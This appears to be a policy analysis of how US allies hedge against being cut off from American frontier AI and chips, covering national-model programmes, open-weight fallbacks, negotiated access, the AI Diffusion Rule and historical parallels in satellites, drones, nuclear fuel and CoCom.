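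The White House had a reasonable case for testing in America first, since the US government would have to deal with many of the consequences of a dangerous release. But American testers could have gone first without shutting out British testers for long, and the British might have found problems that the Americans missed. The request also meant that fewer experts would be looking for dangers in models that Americans were about to use.

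This time there was no licence requirement or threat of prosecution, at least in public, but the companies complied with the request. An ally trying to judge whether it would keep its access would have found no warning of this in American export rules.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the White House's reversal, by 11 October, as a sign of a softer approach to international safety work. In both disputes, Washington at least partly backed down within about three weeks. British officials can reasonably expect a protest to work again. They have less reason to expect a warning, and Washington does not appear to have promised Britain or any other ally not to interfere with access to the next model.

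## How allies respond to the risk of being cut off

Since June 2026, governments that use American AI have had to plan for losing it. Few have stopped using it, but most are adding some protection, such as a national model, a second supplier, a downloaded model that nobody can switch off, or an agreement with Washington about access.

### A model of the buyer's decision

The earlier comparison between an American and a Chinese system gives a general rule. If American AI is worth *V* a year to a country, the best alternative is worth *A*, and a cut-off with yearly probability *p* would cost *L*, the country does better with American AI as long as

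*V* − *pL* > *A*, which means *p* < (*V* − *A*) / *L*.

The table shows how the limit moves, using invented numbers.

| Situation (*V* is always 100) | *A* | *L* | Stays while *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 200 | 15% |
| Chinese models fall further behind | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| Free models nearly catch up | 90 | 200 | 5% |
| The country comes to depend more on American AI | 70 | 400 | 7.5% |
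| The country learns to switch suppliers quickly | 70 | 100 | 30% |

For many buyers, the best alternative to American AI is a Chinese model, so chip controls that slow Chinese developers make American AI easier to sell, even to buyers who have begun to doubt Washington's reliability. In the second row, these controls raise the cutoff risk that the country is willing to accept by ten percentage points. The benefit disappears if the same controls also raise the buyer's own risk of being cut off by ten points, and the November rule may have had that effect in Malaysia and Brazil.

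Threatening to cut off access raises *p*. The two interruptions of 2026 would put *p* far above 15% if each had cost 200, but both were short and cost much less. Buyers have more to fear from one long cut-off than from several short ones.

Deeper dependence raises *L*. QUT, an Australian university, reported in June that the country's universities, government agencies and health systems had built American-hosted models deeply into their operations. This presumably makes the models more useful to them, so *V* rises too.

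Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium" (*V* − *A* in the model). If AI advances quickly and the premium is large, Washington has more reason and more ability to restrict its best systems. Allies would then face the highest risk of a cut-off when they had the least choice of supplier, so their continued buying would not show that they trusted Washington. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that American leverage will last only while the gap stays large and allies find the terms credible.

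A country can also keep buying American AI and pay for a fallback. Suppose the fallback costs 5 a year and reduces the loss in a cut-off from 200 to 80. At a 10% risk of a cut-off, it reduces the expected loss from 20 to 8, which is more than it costs. The country would also keep buying American AI until the risk reached about 31%, compared with 15% without the fallback. A modest national programme can therefore help American exporters, provided the government doesn't force its own companies to use it.

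### Plans from before June 2026

Most of the large allied programmes are older than the June order, so they cannot be a response to it.

The European Union announced InvestAI in February 2025, aiming to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres). In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry signed an agreement for the French developer Mistral to supply AI across the defence establishment. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) reports that France insisted on running everything on French-controlled infrastructure.

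Britain set up a Sovereign AI unit with up to £500 million. According to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge, the unit works like a venture-capital firm, and its investments include Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind. This investment backs a British speciality but would be little help if Britain lost access to Claude.

Canada set aside C$2 billion for computing power in 2024. In April 2026 its leading AI developer, Cohere, agreed a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Fortune (2026) presented the deal as a sign that middle powers were forming a counterweight to the United States and China.

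South Korea has paid groups of companies to compete at building national models. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the country's science ministry says Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. By the ministry's count, South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China. That is impressive for a country of its size, but the count only measures how many models it makes, and its best models still trail the leading American and Chinese ones.

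India approved a five-year AI programme worth about $1.2 billion in March 2024, and its developers have built models for Hindi, Tamil and other Indian languages. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) uses the examples of India and the UAE to conclude that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not rely on a single great power.

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 focused on using AI widely and safely. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, complained that none of the plan's commitments addressed whether Australia would be allowed to use AI at all.

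### What governments have done since

On 30 July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, carrying out a plan that was already 17 months old. It offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings sees this as a smaller public commitment than the one in 2025, though the total would be larger if the private money arrives.

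The change of tone was clearest in Australia. In a speech on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke of making AI as well as adopting it, "building the capability right here". Kim and Brown (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, took this as approval for Australian-made AI. The measures announced that day were more cautious. They included an Office of AI and standards for large data centres. Albanese said in *AI in Australia's interests* that these centres will have to pay for their own new power supply and use less power when the grid is short. The office is also meant to help companies train AI in Australia, but nothing in the standards would keep a foreign model running if Washington ordered it cut off.

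Canada's Mark Carney travelled to Europe in September. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, linked the visit to the search for a way round American control. Britain was reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries that would keep access to future models.

By September Japan had a project called Noetra, with investment from 44 companies and other organisations. It is building models for robots, factories and transport, a field where Japan is strong. But it plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and the US government could refuse to license them.

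So far, allied governments seem to have responded to the order more in speeches than in their budgets. That may be because budgets take a year or more to change, or because they expect the next interruption to be as short as the last.

Independent projects could also strain allies' relations with Washington. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, telling countries that membership of the US-led Pax Silica group was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a purely European or Japanese effort. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

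### Several suppliers, or a copy at home

Buying from several developers is the cheapest protection against being cut off. *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* (Ito, 2026) argues that coercion is much less effective if a government can switch quickly between frontier models. Ito, who co-founded the Japanese company Sakana AI, also wants governments to test models themselves so that they know which ones can replace each other.

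This would have worked well in June, but an order covering every American developer would leave only non-US suppliers, the strongest of which are currently Chinese.

Downloading an open-weight model gives an ally better protection against being cut off, but the model becomes outdated. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Merchant (2026) warns that developers may stop publishing their best models as competition between governments grows. A country could keep the models it had, but they would fall further and further behind the newest ones.

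American companies also offer services meant to reduce allies' risk of being cut off. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has a European board, European staff and data centres only in Europe. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Froman suggests this may be as close as allies get to digital sovereignty. It should protect customers against some interference, but Merchant points out that Washington has legal authority over American companies wherever their data centres are, and that a host country might not prevail if the two governments gave conflicting orders.

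### Bargaining for guaranteed access

Merchant wants Australia to negotiate with three parties. The US government would name access to frontier AI as a shared priority and exempt Australia from export controls on models. The leading developers would promise the Australian government timely access to the same models as American agencies, and would treat Australian businesses no worse than American ones. The cloud companies would guarantee computing capacity for sensitive work in return for land, energy and planning permission.

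AUKUS provides a precedent for the exemption. Washington certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own, which allowed defence trade without licences.

Agreements of this kind have a mixed record. Britain has memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that commit each developer to helping the British government use AI. But when the White House asked the developers in September to withhold new models from British testers, they complied. Washington also suspended a technology agreement with Britain over unrelated trade disputes. Australia and the United States agreed in October 2025 to negotiate a similar deal but had not finished it by the following August.

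A country's assets therefore matter more than the agreements it signs. Merchant looks for assets that the American AI industry needs and cannot replace or easily buy elsewhere. By that test, Australia has a strong position only in processed neodymium and praseodymium, two metals used in magnets. A second refinery could add gallium, of which China makes 98%.

Australia could also host data centres where American companies train their models. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* argues that the Americans would then need Australia as much as Australia needs them. This overstates Australia's leverage, because a company that lost an Australian data centre would have a serious but temporary problem, while Australia could lose access to the best models altogether.

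Other allies have more to bargain with. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, describes an essay Judith Dada wrote in the Economist after the June order, which proposed that countries combine their strengths, including Dutch chip-printing machines, Korean memory and Japanese chip-making equipment. Together these countries could seriously damage American chip supply.

Using that power would create a problem for Washington's strategy of restricting rivals, which depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments. They would be among those making the threat, and if Washington treats them badly over access to US models, they have less reason to help restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Brookings advises against using these positions as threats because that would invite the confrontation allies are trying to avoid. Chicago Policy Review adds that the more the United States depends on a foreign supplier,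 the harder it will try to build a replacement at home.

### Import or build?

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, is the best-known advocate of importing. He also helped write the Foundation for American Innovation's proposal for selling American AI to allies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) advised middle powers to compete at using frontier AI instead of building it.

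In *Import Imperatives*, written before the June order, Leicht proposes a different protection against each danger. If suppliers raise prices, a buyer needs to be able to switch suppliers. If they ration computing power, it needs several providers with data centres in different countries. If they cut the buyer off, it needs secure infrastructure for national security and a fallback model shared among allies, perhaps Mistral's. He warns that a government with an expensive national model will be tempted to make its companies use it even when a foreign one is better.

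The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks the import strategy is a trap. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she responds to a later essay in which Leicht proposed combining American models with European factories. She argues that bargaining power depends on having alternatives, and that a manufacturer loses them once one company's model runs through all its systems. She also argues that contracts will not help for long, because circumstances change and the stronger side rewrites the terms. She says Europe already made this mistake when its businesses came to rely on American search engines and app stores. Caffarra's *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) concludes that Europe must build its own AI stack.

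Britain's experience supports her doubts about contracts. Her argument about alternatives also fits the buyer's model, in which a customer that cannot switch has a high *L*. But Europe's own stack would still need American chips for years. Merchant makes the same objection to Australian plans, saying they replace dependence on an American cloud with dependence on an American chip designer. That change still helps, because an embargo takes much longer to hurt a country that owns its chips.

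#### The cost of reaching the frontier

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a serious attempt by a group of democracies to build a frontier model would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. Between $275 billion and $300 billion would pay for about three million Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them. Another $65 billion would go on staff, many of them hired from American laboratories, and $80 billion on subsidies and compensation to keep voters' support. Leicht says he is not an expert on data centres and that these figures could be far off.

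The United States Studies Centre cites a much lower number, a forecast that training one frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Leicht's figure also includes the experiments before the final training run, the AI agents that do much of a laboratory's work, and several years of keeping up.

The EU, Canada and Australia, the three members he thinks most likely to join, could afford his total together. Spread over four years, it would take about 0.5% of their combined output each year. If Australia paid for it alone, it would have to spend about 7% of its output each year.

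Leicht estimates that soon after the data centres opened, a first model could be a few months behind the frontier, and that a true frontier model would take perhaps two years if things went well. Washington might refuse to sell the chips once it took the project seriously. Members might also leave if the United States offered them a better deal.

Reed treats a joint project by middle powers to build frontier models as a last resort. In a July interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said the aim should be "broad, alliance-wide supply-chain integration", although a summary of the interview presents him as wanting the joint project.

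#### Is a weaker national model worth having?

Leicht and Merchant both argue against cheaper national models because a model behind the frontier would be too weak to replace American ones if Washington cut off access, and importing is cheaper if it doesn't. The most detailed Australian proposal would cost A$4.5 billion to A$5 billion over five years, and Merchant expects it to produce a model behind the frontier at best. Results in other countries so far support her view. France, the UAE, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have each invested billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models, according to the United States Studies Centre.

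But their argument does not address the kind of cut-off that has actually happened, which was sudden and short. A hospital or payments system then needs something that works well enough for a few weeks. The Strategist says a model under national control makes the difference between a cut-off that "inconveniences you and one that incapacitates you". That is probably right for routine government work, but much less convincing for finding software flaws, where an attacker may have the better model.

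A country could run an open-weight model on local servers as its fallback instead of training its own. It would serve the same purpose, and someone else has already paid to train it.

| Option | Cost | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition frontier project | About $500 billion over four years | Perhaps two years to a frontier model | As good as the best, if it works |
| National model | A$4.5–5 billion over five years in the Australian proposal | Years | Behind the frontier |
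| Open-weight model on local servers | Chips, power and staff | Months, if chips are available | About six to eight months behind for the best Chinese models |
| Negotiated access | Concessions, plus the usual fees | Australia's talks were unfinished after ten months | The best, while access lasts |

For most middle-sized countries, importing frontier models and keeping an open-weight model as a fallback looks like the best value. The fallback needs enough local chips to run essential services, and staff who have practised switching to it. Training a model at home makes sense mainly where a government will not trust a Chinese one, as in defence, or if developers stop releasing good open-weight models. Even then, sharing one between countries, as Kim and Brown suggest for Britain, Canada and Australia, would be cheaper.

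This advice assumes that free models stay fairly close to the frontier. If the gap grew quickly, a fallback would lose much of its value, and Washington would have more reason to keep the best systems at home. Allies would then have to bargain harder or attempt something like Leicht's project. If they waited until they had permanently lost access, they would need about two years to build a replacement, and they might no longer be able to buy the American chips for it.

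## What satellites, drones and nuclear fuel show

Washington has restricted AI chips for only four years and has cut allies off from models only briefly, so their long-run effects are still guesswork. It has much more experience with satellites, armed drones, nuclear fuel and, during the Cold War, computers.

### Commercial satellites

In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. American engineers helped investigate the failure, and Congress feared that their advice would also improve China's missiles. Starting in 1999, it regulated commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's export rules for weapons.

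Congress was worried about China, but the rules applied to sales everywhere. They also covered foreign products that contained American parts, so a French company that built one American component into a satellite needed American permission to export the satellite. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), no other country controlled foreign satellites in this way.

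In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets and which supposedly contained no controlled American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) surveyed American companies and universities. One respondent called itself "the supplier of last choice", and 257 said that export controls had led foreigners to avoid American products or design them out.

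The American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. American companies and the industry's lobby group, who both wanted looser rules, gave different estimates of the damage from ITAR. The companies blamed it for about $588 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. The lobby group put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year, according to SpaceDaily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*.

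In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, Hoffner (2020) doubts that the rules caused most of the fall. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s bankrupted two American satellite operators, Iridium and Globalstar, and made customers scarce. The American share was also recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, a year before the looser rules took effect. Hoffner adds that the industry counts revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the order. Many of the satellites counted in 1996–98 were therefore ordered under an earlier period of ITAR control.

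The timing is still consistent with the rules having contributed to the fall, because satellites launched between 2002 and 2005 would mostly have been ordered from 1999 to 2002, when the new rules would first have put buyers off. The recovery is much harder for ITAR's critics to explain. If the rules had caused most of the fall, the American share should not have reached a record while they were still in force.

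Component makers may have suffered more lasting harm than the overall market share suggests. One respondent to the government survey said that European companies had asked local suppliers to design similar products, which then competed with the originals in the American market. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) quotes an industry figure, Fleeter, who thought nobody abroad would have developed their own star trackers (instruments that measure which way a satellite is pointing) if America had supplied them more openly. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, told Via Satellite (2011) that the market share was "permanently lost". His claim may hold for star trackers, though it was wrong for satellites as a whole.

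The ITAR-free satellites were Europe's best-known attempt to do without American parts, but they had contained controlled ones from the start. SpaceNews reported that American suppliers had been misclassifying hardware since about 2000. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, first dropped the ITAR-free label and then the whole product line. Some sovereign AI projects also depend on American parts, though more openly. Japan's Noetra, for example, plans to run on Nvidia chips.

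By 2012 the Defense and State Departments had concluded that the rules for allies achieved very little. In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and refused or returned 0.3%, or about six. The other applicants waited for approval that was almost certain. If Commerce approves nearly every Malaysian or Brazilian application for AI chips, its November rule will also delay applicants and achieve very little.

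The November 2014 reform returned control of most commercial satellite exports to the Commerce Department and made it easier to supply those 36 countries. It kept the ban on exports to China, which is so strict that a single American connector can block the export of a European satellite there. Hoffner thinks Congress would not have accepted the reform without that strict ban.

### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal agreement to limit the spread of missiles. It began in 1987 and now has 35 member countries. Members are supposed to refuse almost all exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and the agreement treats large drones the same way. The United States followed it strictly and refused to sell its best armed drones to most Middle Eastern governments.

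China, which is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, sold its CH-4 and Wing Loong drones to Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt, Iraq, Algeria and Pakistan, according to Army Recognition. An analyst told FlightGlobal that American policy had "forced" Saudi Arabia and the UAE to buy Chinese drones. General Atomics had offered a weaker version of its Predator that complied with the agreement, but only the UAE bought it, and in small numbers. Nvidia did much better with its weakened H20 chip, because its Chinese customers had few good alternatives.

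The Washington Institute also blames American refusals to sell drones for letting China, Turkey and others supply those buyers instead. But *Army Recognition* attributes China's success to low prices, fast delivery and few political conditions. China might therefore have won many of the poorer buyers even if Washington had approved every request. The refusals probably mattered most in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which could afford American drones and wanted them.

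Some customers were also unhappy with what they bought. Jordan reportedly decided to get rid of its CH-4s, and Iraq had trouble keeping its own in service.

The Trump administration loosened its reading of the agreement in July 2020 (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). In September 2025 it went further and began to treat large drones like fighter jets instead of missiles, according to Al-Monitor (2025). That made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy the more than 100 American MQ-9s it had requested that spring. Saudi Arabia had used Chinese drones for years but evidently was not locked into them. General Atomics has also signed $12 billion of deals for the MQ-9B, a newer model, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*.

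The looser policy has not driven China out. Al-Monitor's *How Iran war is giving China an opening in Gulf drone market* (2026) reports that China's role in Gulf defence is still growing because its drones remain cheaper, quicker to obtain and less restricted. The UAE now also makes its own drones and missiles through its state-owned arms company, EDGE. Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (2026) reports that EDGE is expanding into Europe, helped by demand from the war. The American refusals gave the UAE another reason to build an arms industry, though a rich country with dangerous neighbours might have built one anyway.

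The policy failed to stop the spread of armed drones. Buyers got good enough drones elsewhere, and Washington lost the chance to attach conditions to their use. Chinese open-weight models now offer AI buyers a similar alternative, but Chinese AI chips are still too scarce to do so.

### Nuclear fuel

Most nuclear reactors run on enriched uranium, in which about 3% of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235, compared with less than 1% in natural uranium. Enriching the uranium much further makes it usable in a bomb. Until the early 1970s, three plants owned by the US government supplied nearly all the enriched uranium for commercial reactors outside the communist countries.

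Washington used this position much as advocates of AI exports propose to use chips. It offered dependable fuel for up to 30 years so that other countries would have less reason to build their own plants, and it set conditions on how they could use the fuel. GAO's *Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy* (1980) describes how buyers came to doubt the offer.

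The trouble began in late 1972, when the government paused new long-term contracts for nine months. The contracts it introduced in 1973 made customers sign up eight years before the first delivery, pay some money in advance, and buy a fixed amount for ten years whether they needed it or not. The Arab oil embargo then set off a rush for nuclear power. By July 1974 the American plants had no capacity left to sell, and in August the government stopped taking orders. It did not start again for almost four years.

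A shortage caused the 1974 halt. Washington had not set out to deny anyone fuel, but that made little difference to utilities with reactors to run. Politics also affected who got the last of the supply. In June 1974, to honour presidential promises, the government signed provisional contracts to fuel two reactors in Iran and one each in Egypt and Israel, according to GAO's *Allocation of Uranium Enrichment Services to Fuel Foreign and Domestic Nuclear Reactors*. Politics could similarly affect who gets AI chips if Washington promises large numbers to favoured governments during a shortage.

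The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 committed the United States to being a reliable supplier but also required stricter export conditions and renegotiation of existing agreements. Foreign customers asked for and got a clause that let them cancel their contracts without charge if the United States passed new export conditions. Staff at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, reported in 1979 that Europeans saw American policy as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive".

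#### Did the halt create Europe's suppliers?

The order of events suggests that it did not.

| Year | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Begins to expand its old plants | Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands form Urenco |
| 1973 | Introduces stricter contracts | France and its partners set up Eurodif |
| 1974 | Stops taking orders | Both ventures are already under way |
| 1978 | Takes orders again and passes the new Act | Both are competing for customers |

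European governments wanted a second source of nuclear fuel before they had any strong reason to distrust the United States as a supplier, and the oil embargo made them want it more. The US halt on new long-term contracts also helped other suppliers, because for almost four years anyone who needed one had to go elsewhere. An internal NRC memo from 1979 said that US progress in winning back a strong position "has not been encouraging".

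Even with this help, the new suppliers took a long time to matter. Urenco's plants were due to produce 500,000 units of enrichment in 1980, nine years after it was founded. That was enough for about five large reactors, which each need about 100,000 units a year. Eurodif planned to produce 10.8 million units, enough for about 100 reactors. Its members had agreed in advance to buy fixed shares of its output, which gave it guaranteed demand that most European AI developers lack.

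The American share of foreign demand for enrichment was still about 71% in 1979, and officials expected it to fall to 43% by 1990. A later study for Congress's budget office, *Uranium Enrichment* (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, 1983), put the share below 60% and projected that it would drop below 35% within ten years.

By then price was a large part of the problem. The United States charged $140 a unit, while foreign suppliers charged $100 to $120. American law required the government to recover its full costs, and its old plants used about 20 times as much electricity as the gas centrifuges Urenco used. World demand had also fallen short of forecasts, so buyers could choose among suppliers.

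Evidence against the 1978 Act itself is weak. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) found little sign that American companies had lost any exports because of it, although earlier non-proliferation policies had contributed to the loss of reactor orders in Brazil and Iran. The American share of reactor exports had already fallen from 86% in 1970–73 to under 50% in 1974–79, before the Act could have had much effect.

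GAO nonetheless concluded that using enrichment to influence other governments had become "an outdated and unrealistic idea". Washington had tightened its conditions just as its customers were gaining alternatives. If Washington wants security commitments in return for AI chips, it will probably get better terms while China has few chips to sell.

GAO also saw some good in the European plants, because they were in stable, friendly countries and because a choice of suppliers left other governments with less excuse to enrich uranium themselves. A strong European or Japanese AI supplier would likewise reduce American influence, but it might keep some customers from turning to China.

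The United States eventually became a customer of foreign suppliers. Its last large American-owned enrichment plant closed in 2013, after the Fukushima accident had cut demand, according to E&E News' *Nuclear fuel crisis could foil industry’s US revival*. In 2022 about 20% of its enriched uranium came from Russia, as Sobalvarro (2025) notes, and a Urenco subsidiary now enriches uranium in New Mexico. An interruption in 1974 is a weak explanation for this change. Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* puts more weight on failed attempts to replace the old plants with centrifuges or lasers, and on a post-Cold War deal to buy Russian uranium.

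### CoCom and Soviet computers

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc from about 1950 to 1994. Its members were most of the NATO countries, Japan and later Australia. They agreed on lists of controlled goods, but no treaty bound them, and each government issued its own licences.

The Soviet Union stayed well behind in computing. In the 1970s Time reported that Western experts put the lag at three to ten years, depending on the technology, and that the gap was not closing. A commentary in Asia Times cites estimates that the country was at least seven years behind in electronics by the mid-1980s. China's best AI models, by comparison, are about six to eight months behind.

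CoCom did not prevent smuggling or spying. A panel of the US National Academies reported that between 1976 and 1980 the Soviet acquisition programme met more than 3,500 requests from industry for Western hardware and documents. By the Soviets' own estimate, about 70% of the items they obtained were under export control. The Soviets still did not catch up. A stolen computer was often out of date by the time they learned to copy it, and it came without the supplier's engineers or a steady supply of spare parts.

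Moscow's own choices make it hard to tell how much of the lag CoCom caused. Cappiello's *Minding the Gap* describes how the Soviet leadership decided in 1967 to import Western computers to jump-start production at home. Copying looked cheaper than continuing with Soviet designs, but it tied Soviet industry to machines that Western companies were about to replace. Cappiello argues that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap far more than either side expected. A planned economy with little competition would probably have lagged anyway.

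*Asia Times* contrasts the Soviet Union with China, which faced much milder restrictions, bought most of the electronics it wanted and built a large industry. That fits the view that controls work, but China also opened its economy to competition and foreign investment, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from controls.

#### Keeping the allies together

CoCom's members often disagreed about how strict to be. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique of the American system, says that the United States required licences for about 40% of its industrial exports and set far tighter limits than its partners did. In the late 1970s American officials persuaded European companies to give up computer sales to the Soviet Union. President Carter at first refused a licence for a similar sale by the American company Sperry-Univac, but then approved it, which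 infuriated the Europeans. Dutch officials could have the same complaint today if Washington asked them to restrict ASML further while approving sales of Nvidia's H200.

The worst breach came in the early 1980s, when Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the Soviets with advanced machine tools and the systems to control them. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* reports that Norway's trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, while Japan's recorded them as older models that CoCom did not restrict. The suppliers updated the software on site until 1984. Of the evasion cases ChinaTalk describes, only this one led to a strong American response.

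CoCom survived these quarrels for over 40 years. Its members feared the Soviet Union, and few of their electronics companies depended on Soviet customers. Restricting exports to China today costs allies more, because companies such as ASML sell so much there.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Denial worked best under CoCom, where nearly all the capable suppliers took part, and worst with drones, where a capable supplier had not joined the agreement. Unreliable American supply did the most lasting damage in nuclear fuel, where European governments had already begun to pay for alternatives. In satellites, the main alternative faded once it turned out to still need American parts. Unreliable supply seems to help existing competitors much more than it creates new ones.

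Different parts of the AI stack therefore resemble different cases.

| Part of the AI stack | Closest case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | CoCom | China is a much more valuable customer than the Soviet Union was |
| Chips for friendly countries | Nuclear fuel | No rival supplier has much spare capacity yet |
| Models for friendly countries | Drones | The substitute is free to download |

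AI changes much faster than satellites, drones or nuclear fuel. Uranium enriched in 1978 was as useful as uranium enriched in 1974, so a utility that could wait for supply to resume lost only time. A customer cut off from AI for four years would fall several generations behind. Buyers therefore have reason to hedge against a cutoff sooner than the Europeans did with nuclear fuel. But a new chip supplier might take a decade to become a serious alternative, as Urenco did.

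Chip making is also harder to reproduce than enrichment. Urenco mainly had to master one machine, the centrifuge, and build thousands of them. A country that wanted to replace American AI chips would need advanced lithography machines, memory, design software and a factory like those in Taiwan, so allies are less likely to manage without American supply. But in 1974 the US government owned its whole enrichment industry, whereas American chip companies now depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, which gives those suppliers some leverage.

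Models are the easiest part of AI to copy. A Soviet agent who stole a computer had one computer, and Soviet factories struggled to make more, but someone who steals or downloads a model's weights can run as many copies as the available chips allow. CoCom's record therefore supports controls on chips and chip-making machines much more than controls on models.

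## Policies that combine access and denial

A government that restricts chip exports has to decide which friendly countries may buy chips, how many, and on what terms. The Biden administration tried to settle these questions worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published in January 2025, a week before leaving office.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI diffusion rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains. It sorted countries into three groups with different exemptions and caps. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* reports 18 close allies and about 120 countries with caps.

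| Group | Examples | Chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Britain, France, Japan | Almost no limits | Companies based there could receive them under strict security |
| Middle group | India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia | 50,000 H100s per country for 2025–27, or 100,000 with a government agreement | Companies based there could not receive them |
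| Countries under an arms embargo | China, Russia | Already banned | Nobody could store them there |

A company in the middle group could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, an allowance meant for research and modest commercial use. The Carnegie Endowment considered this too generous because a buyer could set up shell companies. Thirty of them could have bought 51,000 chips in a year, more than the cap for a whole country.

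Cloud companies could exceed the caps by becoming trusted operators, which required them to meet security standards, report regularly and keep most of their advanced chips at home. An American operator with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them. Even trusted operators could not build the largest data centres in much of the world.

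#### Objections

Some governments objected to their place in the ranking at least as much as to the caps. Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the rule "a bad signal for Poland" and said Washington did not understand that it had a loyal ally, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy*. An Israeli official complained that leaving Israel out undermined its collaboration with the United States. The rule also split the European Union, placing ten members among the close allies and 17 in the middle group. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania warned that the split would create "artificial divisions" in the EU's single market.

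For most of these countries the cap would not have mattered much for several years, since few data centres hold anywhere near 50,000 H100s. India was an exception, with the same quota as Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people. The rule also described no way for a country to join the favoured group, so a government that agreed to everything Washington asked could double its cap but would stay in the lower group.

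According to Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, Nvidia, Oracle and seven Republican senators said the system was too complex and would drive allies to Chinese suppliers. China had too few chips in 2025 to supply allies on a large scale. The complaint about complexity was stronger because, as the Wilson Center pointed out, the government had no system for tracking the world's computing power in real time. When a country's quota was nearly full, officials would also have had to choose which of two competing American companies could sell it the last chips.

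#### What came after

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The bureau promised a replacement and meanwhile issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's chips, on letting Chinese developers train models with American chips, and on preventing smuggling. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that exporters would have to check their customers more carefully but could do business in countries the old rule would have limited.

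Since then, Washington has mostly dealt with countries separately. Some have done far better than they would have under the Diffusion Rule. The 35,000 Blackwell chips approved for Saudi Arabia's Humain in November 2025 are equivalent to roughly 87,500 H100s, so that approval exceeded the rule's standard three-year cap for the whole country.

Other countries have done worse. Carnegie predicted in May 2025 that controls on particular smuggling hotspots would keep pushing the trade to new places, such as India, Latin America or elsewhere in Asia. The November 2026 rule listed four countries in Southeast Asia and Brazil. Washington seems to be rebuilding a middle group a few countries at a time, but without telling them how many chips they can count on. A Malaysian company that could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule now needs one.

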